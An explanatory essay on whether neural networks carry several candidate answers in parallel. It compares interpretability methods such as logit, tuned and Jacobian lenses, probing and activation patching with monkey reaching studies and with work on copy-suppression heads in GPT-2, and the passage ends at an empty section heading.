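# Do neural networks carry several candidate answers in parallel until output?

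## The question and the tools for looking inside a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which training sets through repeated small corrections. It passes an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, through a series of layers, each of which works on the previous layer's result. The network then outputs an answer, such as a next word, a label or a move. Researchers can record every intermediate state, but these states are long lists of numbers, and researchers disagree about what they contain before the network reaches an answer.

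When a language model completes the sentence "The French city I visited last summer was" with "Paris", its middle layers may have held Paris, Lyon and a few other cities side by side, with only the last layers picking one. Alternatively, Paris may have become the leading answer early, and the later layers only refined it. A third possibility is that the network never held separate candidates, only one graded state, roughly "big French city, more likely the capital", which became a list of names only when a researcher's tool translated it into words. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to learn from a runner-up, meaning an answer that the network represented but did not give. Runners-up exist inside the network on the first account, but on the third they are at least partly a product of the tool.

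### One forward pass

Most of the evidence on language comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and every layer adds its own result to that vector:

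hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the state that arrives at layer l, and Fₗ(hₗ) is what the layer adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier positions but not later ones. Because layers only add, a layer can remove something only by adding its negative.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector (written "norm" below) and multiplies it by a fixed table W, the unembedding matrix. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A row acts as an output direction: the further the state points along it, the higher that token's score, or logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

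pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Because an exponential is never zero, every token in the vocabulary gets some probability, even one that would make no sense in the sentence.

This run from input to output is called a forward pass, and each pass is used to choose one next token. A small program outside the network picks the most likely token or draws one at random, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. The network therefore doesn't have to narrow the candidates to one. For example, if the last layer gives Paris and Lyon equal scores, a random draw can select either.

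### Reading the middle layers

Every intermediate state has the same shape as the last one, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output step early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens:

LogitLens(hₗ) = W · norm(hₗ)

The formula gives the output the model would produce if all later layers contributed nothing. In GPT-2, the readings typically started as nonsense, became words of the right grammatical kind, and then came close to the final answer, often well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading continued with "oreceptor" and a later one with the correct "oregressive". The early-commitment account draws heavily on this picture, in which later layers refine a decent guess. But the same post includes a counterexample, a text that repeated the phrase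 "when people say plasma", where the second "plasma" appeared only in the very last layers. The depth at which an answer appears therefore varies with the task, even within one model.

A middle layer may not use the format that the output step expects, which makes logit-lens readings less reliable. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured how far the lens favours some tokens over others regardless of the input. In the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average reading differed from the average final output by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often the input token. A "runner-up" in a logit-lens reading may therefore be a word that the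 lens overrates regardless of the input.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a small trained correction for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ until the reading comes as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. This removes most of the bias. But because the training target is the end of the computation, the correction learns to predict the final answer from any relevant information in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeat the criticism in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and add that both lenses are correlational, meaning they recover information from a state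 without testing whether later layers use it.

The choice of lens can move the apparent moment of decision by most of the network's depth. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of lens on two models with 32 billion parameters. A trained lens put the eventual output first at about 20 per cent of positions from layer 1 onwards, while the logit lens found next to nothing until the final phase. From eight models they derive a strong version of the parallel account. Roughly the first fifth of the layers seeds a set of candidates in superposition, that is, several in one vector at once. The next three fifths narrow the set, and the last fifth writes the winner in a form that the output step can read. (Elsewhere in the field "superposition" usually means something else, namely that a network packs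 more meaningful directions into a vector than the vector has dimensions.)

Their account goes further than their evidence, which is mostly the rate at which the final token ranks among the top few readings, averaged over many positions, along with geometric measures of the layers' updates. The final token is often near the top early on, but testing whether the other words near the top were live alternatives on any given input would take an experiment that changes the internal state.

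Gurnee and colleagues propose a third lens, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the state would alter the final layer, at the current position and at later ones, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix Jₗ is used in place of all the remaining layers, so the reading is softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ)). It estimates what a state makes the model likely to say now or later, so it can detect ideas that the next word doesn't express. Barez and colleagues report that in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens is informative only between about 38 and 92 per cent of the depth. It also reads single tokens, so a longer word may show up only as an ambiguous fragment. Its readings depend on the text used to fit it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one Jacobian lens on English and another on Chinese and applied both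 to the same states of the model Ministral-3-8B. At one layer the two disagreed about the top word on every prompt, while refits in the same language disagreed on at most 10 per cent.

Researchers still use the original logit lens. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, prefer it because they want to know how close a state already is to a readable answer, whereas a trained lens shows what the state will become. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses it only on the last ten layers. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) treats tuned-lens curves as estimates and checks them against the logit lens and against measures that don't refer to the final output. Such checks seem right, because a timing result that appears under only one lens mostly reflects how that lens works.

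### Two cities or one concept

A better lens would still leave a problem unrelated to calibration. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and the vocabulary three words, with output directions Paris (1, 0), Lyon (0, 1) and "city" (0.7, 0.7), and there were no rescaling step. The table shows the result for a state of (2, 2) and for the same state after adding (1, −1).

| State | | Paris | Lyon | "city" |
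|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | logit | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| | probability | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| (3, 1) | logit | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| | probability | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The first state, (2, 2), fits a network that holds two candidates, Paris and Lyon, at equal strength. It fits a network that holds the single concept "French city" equally well, because the same vector can be written as twice Paris plus twice Lyon or as about 2.9 times "city". The push also fits both descriptions, since it could be strengthening Paris and weakening Lyon or turning the general concept towards the capital. To choose between the descriptions, a researcher needs evidence from outside this vector, such as whether different parts of the network write the Paris and Lyon shares, or whether later layers respond to one share without the other.

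The toy example also shows how output directions can hide a tie. The logit of "city" is always 0.7 times the sum of the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon", so whenever those two are equal and positive, "city" beats both. Real vocabularies have the same problem. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, use a sentence about a jester who debates whether to bow first to the king or the woman, then decides on one of them. The sensible continuations are "king" and "woman", with probabilities of about 0.4 each, but GPT-2 gives "woman" 0.5, "queen" 0.2 and "man" 0.1.

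This happens because the output directions of these four words form something like a parallelogram, with king + woman = queen + man. If that held exactly, the logits would add up in the same way, and the probability of "king" times that of "woman" would equal that of "queen" times that of "man". With 0.4 for each of the first pair, the product is 0.16. Splitting the remaining 0.2 between "queen" and "man" gives a product of at most 0.01, so no single state can produce the sensible distribution. As a result, a word that was not one of the sentence's options gets a fifth of the probability, and one of the options drops out of the top three.

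The same caution applies to readings from middle layers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined models that write out additions step by step. Just before one model wrote the digit to carry, the top five words in a layer-23 reading were all variants of "carry", and should not be counted as five candidates. The top word had a probability of 0.074, and the digit itself, 1, ranked 82nd. In another sum, 6 + 8 + 1, 14 ranked above the correct 15. Since 14 is the subtotal before the incoming carry is added, it could be a rival answer or just an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues report a similar case. When Claude silently counted a line of 40 characters, "forty" appeared in the reading together with 39, 41, 43, thirty and fifty. That list could come from one imprecise estimate of length as easily as from six hypotheses.

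The graded account also has an argument from geometry. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, collected the final states that each of six models reached on 1,024 passages of text. At every layer they then counted how many of the 1,023 other final states lay closer to the current state than the one it was heading for. By ordinary straight-line distance, five of the models kept hundreds of such competitors through much of their depth. Later the number collapsed, which looks like a contest with eliminations. But a smooth turn of the vector is enough to cause it. If the alternatives point in random directions, the expected number of competitors is about

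M × (1 − Φ(a√D))

where M is the number of alternatives, D the number of dimensions, a the alignment with the destination and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,023 alternatives and 2,000 dimensions, an alignment of 0.02 leaves about 190 competitors, 0.05 leaves about 13, and 0.08 fewer than one. A tiny, steady change of direction wipes out the field. Two things limit the argument. These competitors are the end states of other texts and not candidate words. And measured by direction, real sets of competitors gained new members while they shrank, which a straight path to the destination would rule out.

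The graded and parallel accounts partly overlap. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies models given symbols from a random process with hidden states. A belief state is a set of probabilities over those hidden states, and one point in a continuous space encodes all of them. That point therefore carries several hypotheses, each with a weight. It is still unclear whether the network can change one weight while the others keep their proportions or whether all the weights change together, and reading the network's activations alone cannot settle this.

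### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's internal activity. The usual linear probe calculates Vhₗ + c, where V and c are learned from labelled examples. A probe can look for properties that no single word expresses, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. However, a flexible probe may succeed by memorising accidental patterns in the data. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. Any accuracy that remains is good evidence that the information is present, but no evidence that the network uses it, because a state can contain information that doesn't affect any later layer.

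To test whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to intervene. Activation patching does this by copying internal activity from one run into another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the state at one layer and position with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was enough to carry the difference between the two answers. If nothing changes, the information may be elsewhere or may exist in several copies. Patching is strong evidence about where an answer travels, but it is weaker than it looks as evidence of rival candidates. The patch brings in "Paris" from another run, so its success does not imply that the Colosseum run already held "Paris" as a runner-up.

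Other interventions work on single directions in a network's activity. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as an interpretable property that corresponds to such a direction. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set. A transcoder uses the same approach to approximate a layer's calculation, rebuilding the layer's output from its input. The accuracy of this reconstruction limits the quality of the features, and a human or another model has to label them.

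Steering adds a chosen direction v to the state, h + αv, to push the output one way, or subtracts it to push the output the other way. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport. "Soccer" stood out in the reading just before the answer, and when they replaced the soccer component with an equal amount of rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new item into the five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials, although the researchers had deliberately chosen items from outside the ten most likely. Steering can therefore produce an answer that was not among the likely candidates, so a successful push gives little evidence about which candidates were present beforehand.

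Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that steer a model towards a task even though the logit lens finds no trace of the answer in them. So when a lens shows only one candidate, the network may still carry others in a form the lens cannot detect.

### Three tests for parallel candidates

If a network carries several candidate answers until late in its computation, it should pass three tests. A network that commits early should fail the third, and one that holds a graded state without separate parts should fail the second.

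(1) Several candidates are readable on a single input, above a matched control. The test uses a single input because an average over many trials can show two options even when each trial held only one. It also needs a control because some words score well everywhere, including the frequent words that early layers tend to favour. A fair control for Lyon is an equally common city name that does not fit the sentence. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows what can happen without a control. One version of the lens seemed to succeed on GPT-2, but it produced only nine different top words across 60 test prompts, and its top five were all filler such as commas and spaces.

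(2) Each candidate can be strengthened or removed separately, with the expected effect on the output. Removal is the stronger test, because steering can easily install new answers. If Lyon was the runner-up, removing Paris should make the network answer Lyon rather than an arbitrary third city, and removing Lyon should leave Paris as the answer. The edit also has to come early enough for later layers to react. Just before the output step, removing Paris favors Lyon by arithmetic alone. In the toy example, deleting the Paris share of (2, 2) leaves (0, 2) and gives Lyon 0.59, whether or not Lyon was ever a separate candidate.

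(3) The choice between the candidates comes late. Commitment is the point in depth or time after which the leading candidate no longer changes. Lenses and patching each give an estimate of it. Curth and colleagues patch the last position of the input layer by layer. From the layer where this patch alone restores the original answer, everything that decides the answer has already reached that position. There is no agreed threshold for "late", so a result is strongest when both methods give the same layers. A late change of leader, or override, is not enough by itself, because a network could drop one answer before forming another. The first test therefore has to succeed at the same layers as the third.

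## Monkeys choosing between two reaches

Neuroscientists have studied a version of this question in monkeys for more than two decades. A monkey sees two places it could reach for and must wait to learn which one will earn it a drink. During the wait, its brain could prepare both reaches, or prepare one and switch if the guess is wrong. The final movement may look the same either way, so much of the evidence comes from electrodes in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area of the frontal lobe whose neurons become active while an animal plans a movement.

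### One running total or two

Models of choice usually start from a decision variable, a quantity that tracks how far a choice leans towards one option. In a standard task, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, many of which move at random, and looks left or right to report where the others are going. Every moment brings a little unreliable evidence. The drift-diffusion model adds it up in a single variable x:

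dx = μ dt + σ dW

The drift μ is the average evidence per unit of time, positive for leftward motion and negative for rightward motion. The term σ dW is random noise of size σ. The monkey chooses left if x reaches an upper bound B first, and right if x reaches −B first. When the motion is strong, the drift dominates, so choices are fast and usually correct. Noise matters more when the motion is weak, and the same stimulus can then lead to different choices on different trials.

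A race model gives each option its own running total, or accumulator:

dL = μ dt + σ dW₁

dR = −μ dt + σ dW₂

The choice is decided by whichever total reaches B first. How much this differs from a single variable depends on the correlation ρ between the two noise terms. If ρ = −1, R always equals −L, and the race is equivalent to the drift-diffusion model. If ρ = 0, both totals can be high at once. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, fitted a race to the choices and reaction times of two monkeys. They assumed a ρ of about −0.71, so the totals share half their variance, and let the bound fall steadily over time. For one monkey, the bound started at 1.03 and fell by 0.42 per second, so after a second the model needed about 40 per cent less evidence to choose.

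Only the race model gives the runner-up a separate state. In the drift-diffusion model, "right" is just a low value of x, so anything that strengthens it weakens "left" by the same amount. Behaviour alone often can't distinguish such models because, as O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018) note in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, they can predict similar choices from fundamentally different mechanisms. This is one reason to look at neurons.

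### Two plans in the premotor cortex

Many premotor neurons have a preferred direction: they fire most when the animal is about to reach that way. Cisek and Kalaska (2005), in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*, used this property to track two options during a delay. The monkey saw two possible targets and had to wait. A later cue, which did not itself point anywhere, identified the correct target, and the monkey reached for it.

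Before the cue, 43 per cent of the task-related neurons with a preferred direction fired if either target lay near that direction. The whole set of neurons carried two sustained signals, one for each target. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other signal fell. The activity also predicted which target the monkey would choose, including when it chose wrongly. Cisek and Kalaska concluded that the motor system first specifies several reaches and then gradually eliminates all but one as information comes in.

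This became the basis of the affordance competition hypothesis, where an affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible. In *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning*, Schach, Lindner and Braun (2022) contrast the hypothesis with the traditional view that the brain perceives, then decides, and only then plans a movement. Under affordance competition, several frontal and parietal areas plan the available actions at the same time, and the decision is the competition between those plans. The idea of preparing several actions at once is much older, and *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* traces it to work by Karl Lashley in 1951.

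### How averaging can create a second plan

The early studies recorded from single electrodes. One neuron fires too irregularly for a single trial to reveal much, so researchers averaged over many trials, which assumes the brain does the same thing each time.

Suppose a monkey sees a left and a right target on each of 100 trials but plans only one reach per trial. One neuron prefers left reaches and another prefers right. In this invented example, each neuron fires at 10 spikes per second when there is no plan, 40 when the monkey plans a reach in the neuron's preferred direction, and 6 when it plans the opposite reach.

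| | Left-preferring neuron | Right-preferring neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 10 | 10 |
| 50 trials planned left | 40 | 6 |
| 50 trials planned right | 6 | 40 |
| Average of the 100 trials | 23 | 23 |

No trial contained two plans, but both averages are more than twice the resting rate, as if the monkey had held two medium-strength plans throughout. The averages don't show that whenever one neuron fired at 40, the other fired at 6. A researcher can see this only by recording both neurons at once.

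Cisek and Kalaska controlled for this by counting how often a neuron's activity exceeded its typical level for targets at right angles to its preferred direction. If that level is 10 in the example, guessing would put each neuron above it on 50 of the 100 trials, whereas two real plans at a steady 23 would put both neurons above it on every trial. A result near 100 per cent therefore suggests two plans rather than guessing.

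Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, showed that the control can identify a monkey that plans one reach at a time if it guesses evenly between the two targets, but not if it strongly favours one. When they simulated an animal that almost always planned the same reach first, the control wrongly indicated two plans.

The example suggests why. If the monkey plans right on 88 of the 100 trials, the right-preferring neuron exceeds 10 on all 88. The left-preferring neuron now averages about 10, the same as with no plan, so it appears not to respond to this pair of targets. The control uses only neurons that respond most to target pairs along their preferred direction, so it would probably exclude the left-preferring neuron. The remaining neurons are active on most trials, whichever target later proves correct.

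### One plan at a time

Dekleva and colleagues then recorded 108 to 154 premotor neurons at once in each session, again in two monkeys. On some trials, two targets appeared on opposite sides of the screen for up to a second, then vanished briefly before one returned as the cue. On others, the monkey saw only one target. The researchers used these single-target trials as a reference, compressing the activity of all the neurons into ten numbers and noting where those numbers clustered for each planned direction. During the blank, the nearest cluster matched the coming reach on 97 per cent of single-target trials in one monkey and 98 per cent in the other.

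For two-target trials, the researchers calculated an index that is near zero when the neural state resembles at most one plan and rises when it resembles both. To check that the index could detect two plans, they also simulated neurons that responded to both targets. The table gives the share of states with an index above 0.2.

| | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| One target, real recordings | 3% | 1% |
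| Two targets, real recordings | 6% | 3% |
| Two targets, simulated double plans | 84% | 87% |

The real two-target trials look almost like single-target trials. The decoded plans also matched what the monkeys did. In one session, 88 per cent of the early activity on left/right trials indicated a rightward reach, and the monkey reached right on 11 of 16 free choices. On average, the early plans were split about 75 to 25 between the two targets of a pair, but the more common target changed between sessions, which makes a fixed physical preference unlikely.

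The monkeys reached for the wrong target on 16 and 27 per cent of cued trials. In over 90 per cent of these errors, they either kept their initial plan despite the cue or adopted the correct plan and then went back. A plan can evidently disappear from the decoded activity and then return to determine the reach, even though the two plans were not visible together. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* reports similar reversals without a contradicting cue. On most free choices the activity indicated one option throughout, but sometimes it switched from one to the other.

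This is strong evidence against two equally weighted plans, at least in this task. It is weaker evidence against a strong plan alongside a faint one, because the simulated double plans gave both targets equal weight. Dekleva and colleagues add that their task required no memorising and involved little time pressure, so the monkeys may have had no reason to prepare both reaches. Long training on a two-target task might also produce double plans that don't normally occur when choosing.

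### Evidence from human movements

People's movements provide a different kind of evidence. In *Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements*, Gallivan, Barton and colleagues (2015) asked nine people to touch one of two slanted rectangles with a hand-held tool. Both rectangles were visible for two seconds before one filled in as the signal to move. Some rectangles required turning the wrist one way, some required turning it the other way, and ambiguous ones allowed either.

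When the ambiguous target filled in, the orientation of the other target still affected the movement. People turned the wrist outwards on 61 per cent of trials when the unused target would have required an outward turn, and on 32 per cent when it would have required an inward one. They also started about 8 milliseconds sooner when the chosen turn suited both targets. None reported doing this on purpose. Gallivan and colleagues argue that the unused target could have this effect only if the brain had fully specified both movements in advance.

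That conclusion seems too strong. A person who had planned only the reach to the unused target could change its direction after the cue and keep the wrist turn already prepared. If this happened on some trials, the percentages would shift in the same way even though the person held only one plan at a time. The experiment shows that an unused option can shape the action, but not that two complete plans coexisted.

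Reaches that begin before the person knows the target are ambiguous in a similar way. They often start out between the two options. Enachescu, Schrater and colleagues (2021), in *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition*, write down both explanations. The brain may average the target positions q₁ and q₂ and plan one reach to the result, or it may plan a reach to each target and average the plans π₁ and π₂:

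q = V₁q₁ + V₂q₂

π = r₁π₁ + r₂π₂

The weights V and r express how attractive each option is at that moment. Both formulas can send the hand towards the middle. Enachescu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an obstacle in front of one target pushed the initial movement away from it. This favours averaged plans, because an obstacle does not change where the targets are. In another experiment, fast reaches went almost exclusively straight to one target, which the researchers took as support for a single flexible plan. In Enachescu and colleagues' own data, reaches towards the middle started later, however likely each target was. Their model reproduces this because two evenly matched plans delay the start and also pull the hand towards the middle.

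If the brain plans in parallel, it probably does so only up to a limit. Schach and colleagues scanned 19 people who saw one, two or four possible targets and had to prepare a sequence of button presses. Seeing the possible targets in advance shortened reaction times when there were one or two, but not when there were four. Activity in parietal and premotor areas rose with both the number of targets and the length of the sequence. A model in which people plan for all the targets, subject to a limit on information, explained this better than a model in which they remember the targets and plan later. Schach and colleagues call the planning "concurrent" rather than "parallel" because a brain scanner is too slow to distinguish parallel planning from rapid switching between plans.

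### Following a single decision

Since Dekleva and colleagues' study, researchers have used larger recordings to follow the decision variable itself. Here too, averages were ambiguous. If a neuron's activity jumps from low to high at a random moment on each trial, the average across trials rises smoothly, just as it would if evidence built up gradually every time. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, explain that distinguishing the two requires seeing the random part of the signal, which averaging removes. Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, had already found two brain areas whose averages looked alike, although on single trials activity drifted in one and came in bursts in the other.

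Steinemann and colleagues recorded up to 203 neurons at once in the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in directing the eyes, while monkeys judged moving dots. On single trials, a weighted sum of their activity wandered and spread out much as the drift-diffusion equation predicts. Early values of this sum helped predict the choice and the reaction time, and later values predicted them better. A decoder trained on activity from one moment also worked at others, so a single number captured most of the developing choice.

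One detail favours a race over a single variable. The electrodes were in the right hemisphere, where many neurons respond to the left-hand target. When the monkey chose left, their average activity reached nearly the same level just before the eye movement, regardless of the strength of the motion. When it chose right, their activity still varied with motion strength until the end. A race predicts this difference because the winner stops at the bound and the loser stops wherever it is at that moment, whereas a single variable would stop at a bound in both cases. The rejected option therefore seems to keep its own graded state until the action, though this comparison again relies on averages.

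Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, returned to the premotor cortex with a more flexible model. Two monkeys decided whether a checkerboard was mainly red or green and touched the matching target. The model describes the decision as a point moving over a landscape Φ:

dx/dt = −D Φ′(x) + √(2D) ξ(t)

The point tends to roll downhill while random noise ξ, with strength D, jostles it. If Φ is a straight slope, the downhill pull is constant and the equation reduces to drift-diffusion. Genkin and colleagues instead inferred a landscape that sloped almost evenly towards the correct choice but had a barrier in front of the wrong one, so the monkey erred only when noise pushed the state over the barrier. They fitted the model without using the monkeys' choices, yet its paths predicted those choices with a median accuracy of 90 per cent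 in one monkey and 73 per cent in the other.

A single variable x can describe a decision even when two populations of neurons compete, so it does not rule out a separate runner-up. Genkin and colleagues obtained a similar landscape from a simulated network with two groups of neurons, one for each option, which compete through a shared group of inhibitory neurons. During a decision, the activity of the two groups follows nearly the same curved path every time, so one number is enough to describe how far along the path the network is.

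The number of dimensions also depends on how the animal has to respond. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) describes an experiment that separated when a monkey decides from what it decides, which a single eye movement normally reports together. The monkeys first looked at a neutral target to show that they had decided, and only later at one of two further targets to show what they had decided. Across 3,566 parietal neurons in 31 sessions, the directions in neural activity that predicted "when" and "what" were almost exactly at right angles, and mostly different neurons carried them. The two signals were still linked, because from 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots appeared, fluctuations in the "what" signal increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the "when" signal.

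The added dimension concerns the timing of the decision, so it is not a second candidate. But it suggests that earlier experiments found a single dimension partly because their task used one movement to report everything. The number of dimensions is therefore a poor measure of the number of candidates.

### Comparison with a transformer

Depth in a transformer is roughly analogous to time in these experiments. In both cases, an early state develops into an output, and a researcher can look for the point of commitment to one option. The averaging problem also applies to transformers, so the first of the three tests requires a single input.

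But a network's depth is only partly comparable to time in the brain. The same parietal neurons keep updating their activity until the decision ends, which can take longer when the choice is hard. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Steinemann and colleagues could apply a decoder trained at one moment to activity at another, whereas the logit lens often fails in middle layers because the layers don't share a format.

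The transformer is also less noisy than the monkey's brain, which makes it easier to study. With the same text and settings, a forward pass produces essentially the same internal states every time, so a researcher can read the complete state on one input, then repeat the run with a single change. Dekleva and colleagues had to estimate each state from a small sample of irregularly firing neurons and could never repeat a trial exactly.

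The brain also has feedback. In the simulated network that Genkin and colleagues used, the two groups suppress each other through the inhibitory neurons, so a small lead can grow until one group is nearly silent. Within a forward pass, no layer can send anything back to an earlier one, so feedback occurs only between passes, through the chosen token. Later layers can subtract a rival answer but don't have to, whereas an arm can reach only one target at a time.

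Monkey recordings also do little to test for separate effects. Neither Cisek and Kalaska nor Dekleva and colleagues silenced the neurons for one target to see whether the monkey would then reach for the other. Researchers can make the equivalent edit directly in a language model and compare the outputs.

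## A remembered fact against a false statement in the prompt

Contradicting something a language model learned in training is an easy way to give it two rival answers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google" from the previous sentence. They call this a competition of mechanisms because recall and copying rely largely on different parts of the network.

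The statements came from CounterFact, a public collection of simple facts that each have a true and a false ending. Ortu and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters, and another 10,000 on Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 ranked the false word above the true one on 96 per cent of its prompts. Pythia ranked the true word higher more often than GPT-2 did, on about 30 per cent of its prompts.

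### From two positions to one

In GPT-2's early layers, the logit lens showed the fact ("Apple") most strongly at the subject ("iPhone") and the false word most strongly at its own position. Besides attention, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The first MLP roughly doubled the fact's average logit at the subject of the second sentence, from 0.9 to 1.93. This fits earlier evidence that MLPs add stored facts to a name.

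The next word depends on the last position, here "by", so attention has to bring both answers there. Each layer's attention has several heads, each with its own learned rule for which earlier positions to read and what information to take from them. At the last position, both answers' logits rose with depth, on average from below 1 to around 15. Which answer is favoured depends on the difference between the two logits. The false word's logit pulled ahead after about the fifth layer, and its lead then grew.

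To find out which parts of the network create this lead, Ortu and colleagues calculated a margin for every attention block and every MLP block:

Δ = BlockLogit(false word) − BlockLogit(true word)

BlockLogit is the block's output at the last position multiplied by the word's row in the unembedding matrix, so it measures how much the block adds directly to that word's logit. A block that adds 2.0 to "Google" and 0.7 to "Apple" has a Δ of 1.3 and favours the false word. In GPT-2, Δ was close to zero in the first five layers. After that, the attention blocks mattered more than the MLPs and mostly favoured the false word, but the last attention block favoured the true word, with a Δ of about −0.8.

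### Heads that lower the copied word

The same formula works for single heads. Four of GPT-2's 144 heads pushed especially hard towards the false word. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, pushed the other way and supplied about 70 per cent of all the negative Δ in the network. (L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero, so it is in the second-to-last layer.)

A negative Δ can mean that a head raises "Apple" or that it lowers "Google". These two heads lowered "Google" by subtracting 1.13 and 1.05 from its logit, more than any other head did, and gave "Apple" no special boost. Like the copying heads, they read mainly from the false word's position. Taken at face value, the two subtractions together cut the odds of "Google" against an unaffected word by a factor of about nine.

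When Ortu and colleagues switched both heads off, GPT-2's share of true answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to 50 per cent. The same edit to three heads in Pythia raised its share from 30 to 50 per cent. So when the models answer with the true fact, it seems to be mainly because these heads suppress the copied word.

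McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already studied L10H7 on ordinary web text. Their example is "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the text. L10H7 picks up that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct "war" more likely. This process accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the output, and it improves GPT-2's predictions overall because the model otherwise copies too readily. (Similar suppression can stop a model from repeating an answer it has already listed.)

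Copying and suppression also develop at different times. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed Pythia models through training on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Early on, the 160-million-parameter model preferred "Mary" to "John" on only 32 per cent of prompts, worse than guessing. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, while the head that would later suppress it gave that name less than 1 per cent of its attention. In three model sizes, transplanting the mature suppressing head into the early model produced 35 to 68 per cent of the total improvement from training.

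### True statements get suppressed too

In GPT-2, heads L10H7 and L11H10 suppress copying in general, so they favour the true answer only when the copied word is false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the heads respond specifically to falsehoods by putting the true word in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If they did, boosting them should not suppress "Apple". But boosting the two heads fivefold pushed GPT-2's share of true answers below 90 per cent, and boosting them tenfold pushed it below 70. Pythia's share also fell below 70 per cent at tenfold, with the model mostly switching to "the" or "also".

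Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62.3 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the true answer. Many prompts are about which company makes a product, and the product's name often begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". GPT-2 can answer these by copying the company's name from the prompt, without recalling the fact. After a tenfold boost, it gave the true answer on 71 per cent of the prompts with such a hint but only 23 per cent of those without one. On 45 per cent of the prompts without a hint, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. So when GPT-2 seemed to recall the true answer despite the false statement, it was probably often copying that answer from the subject.

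### Other models, wordings and subjects

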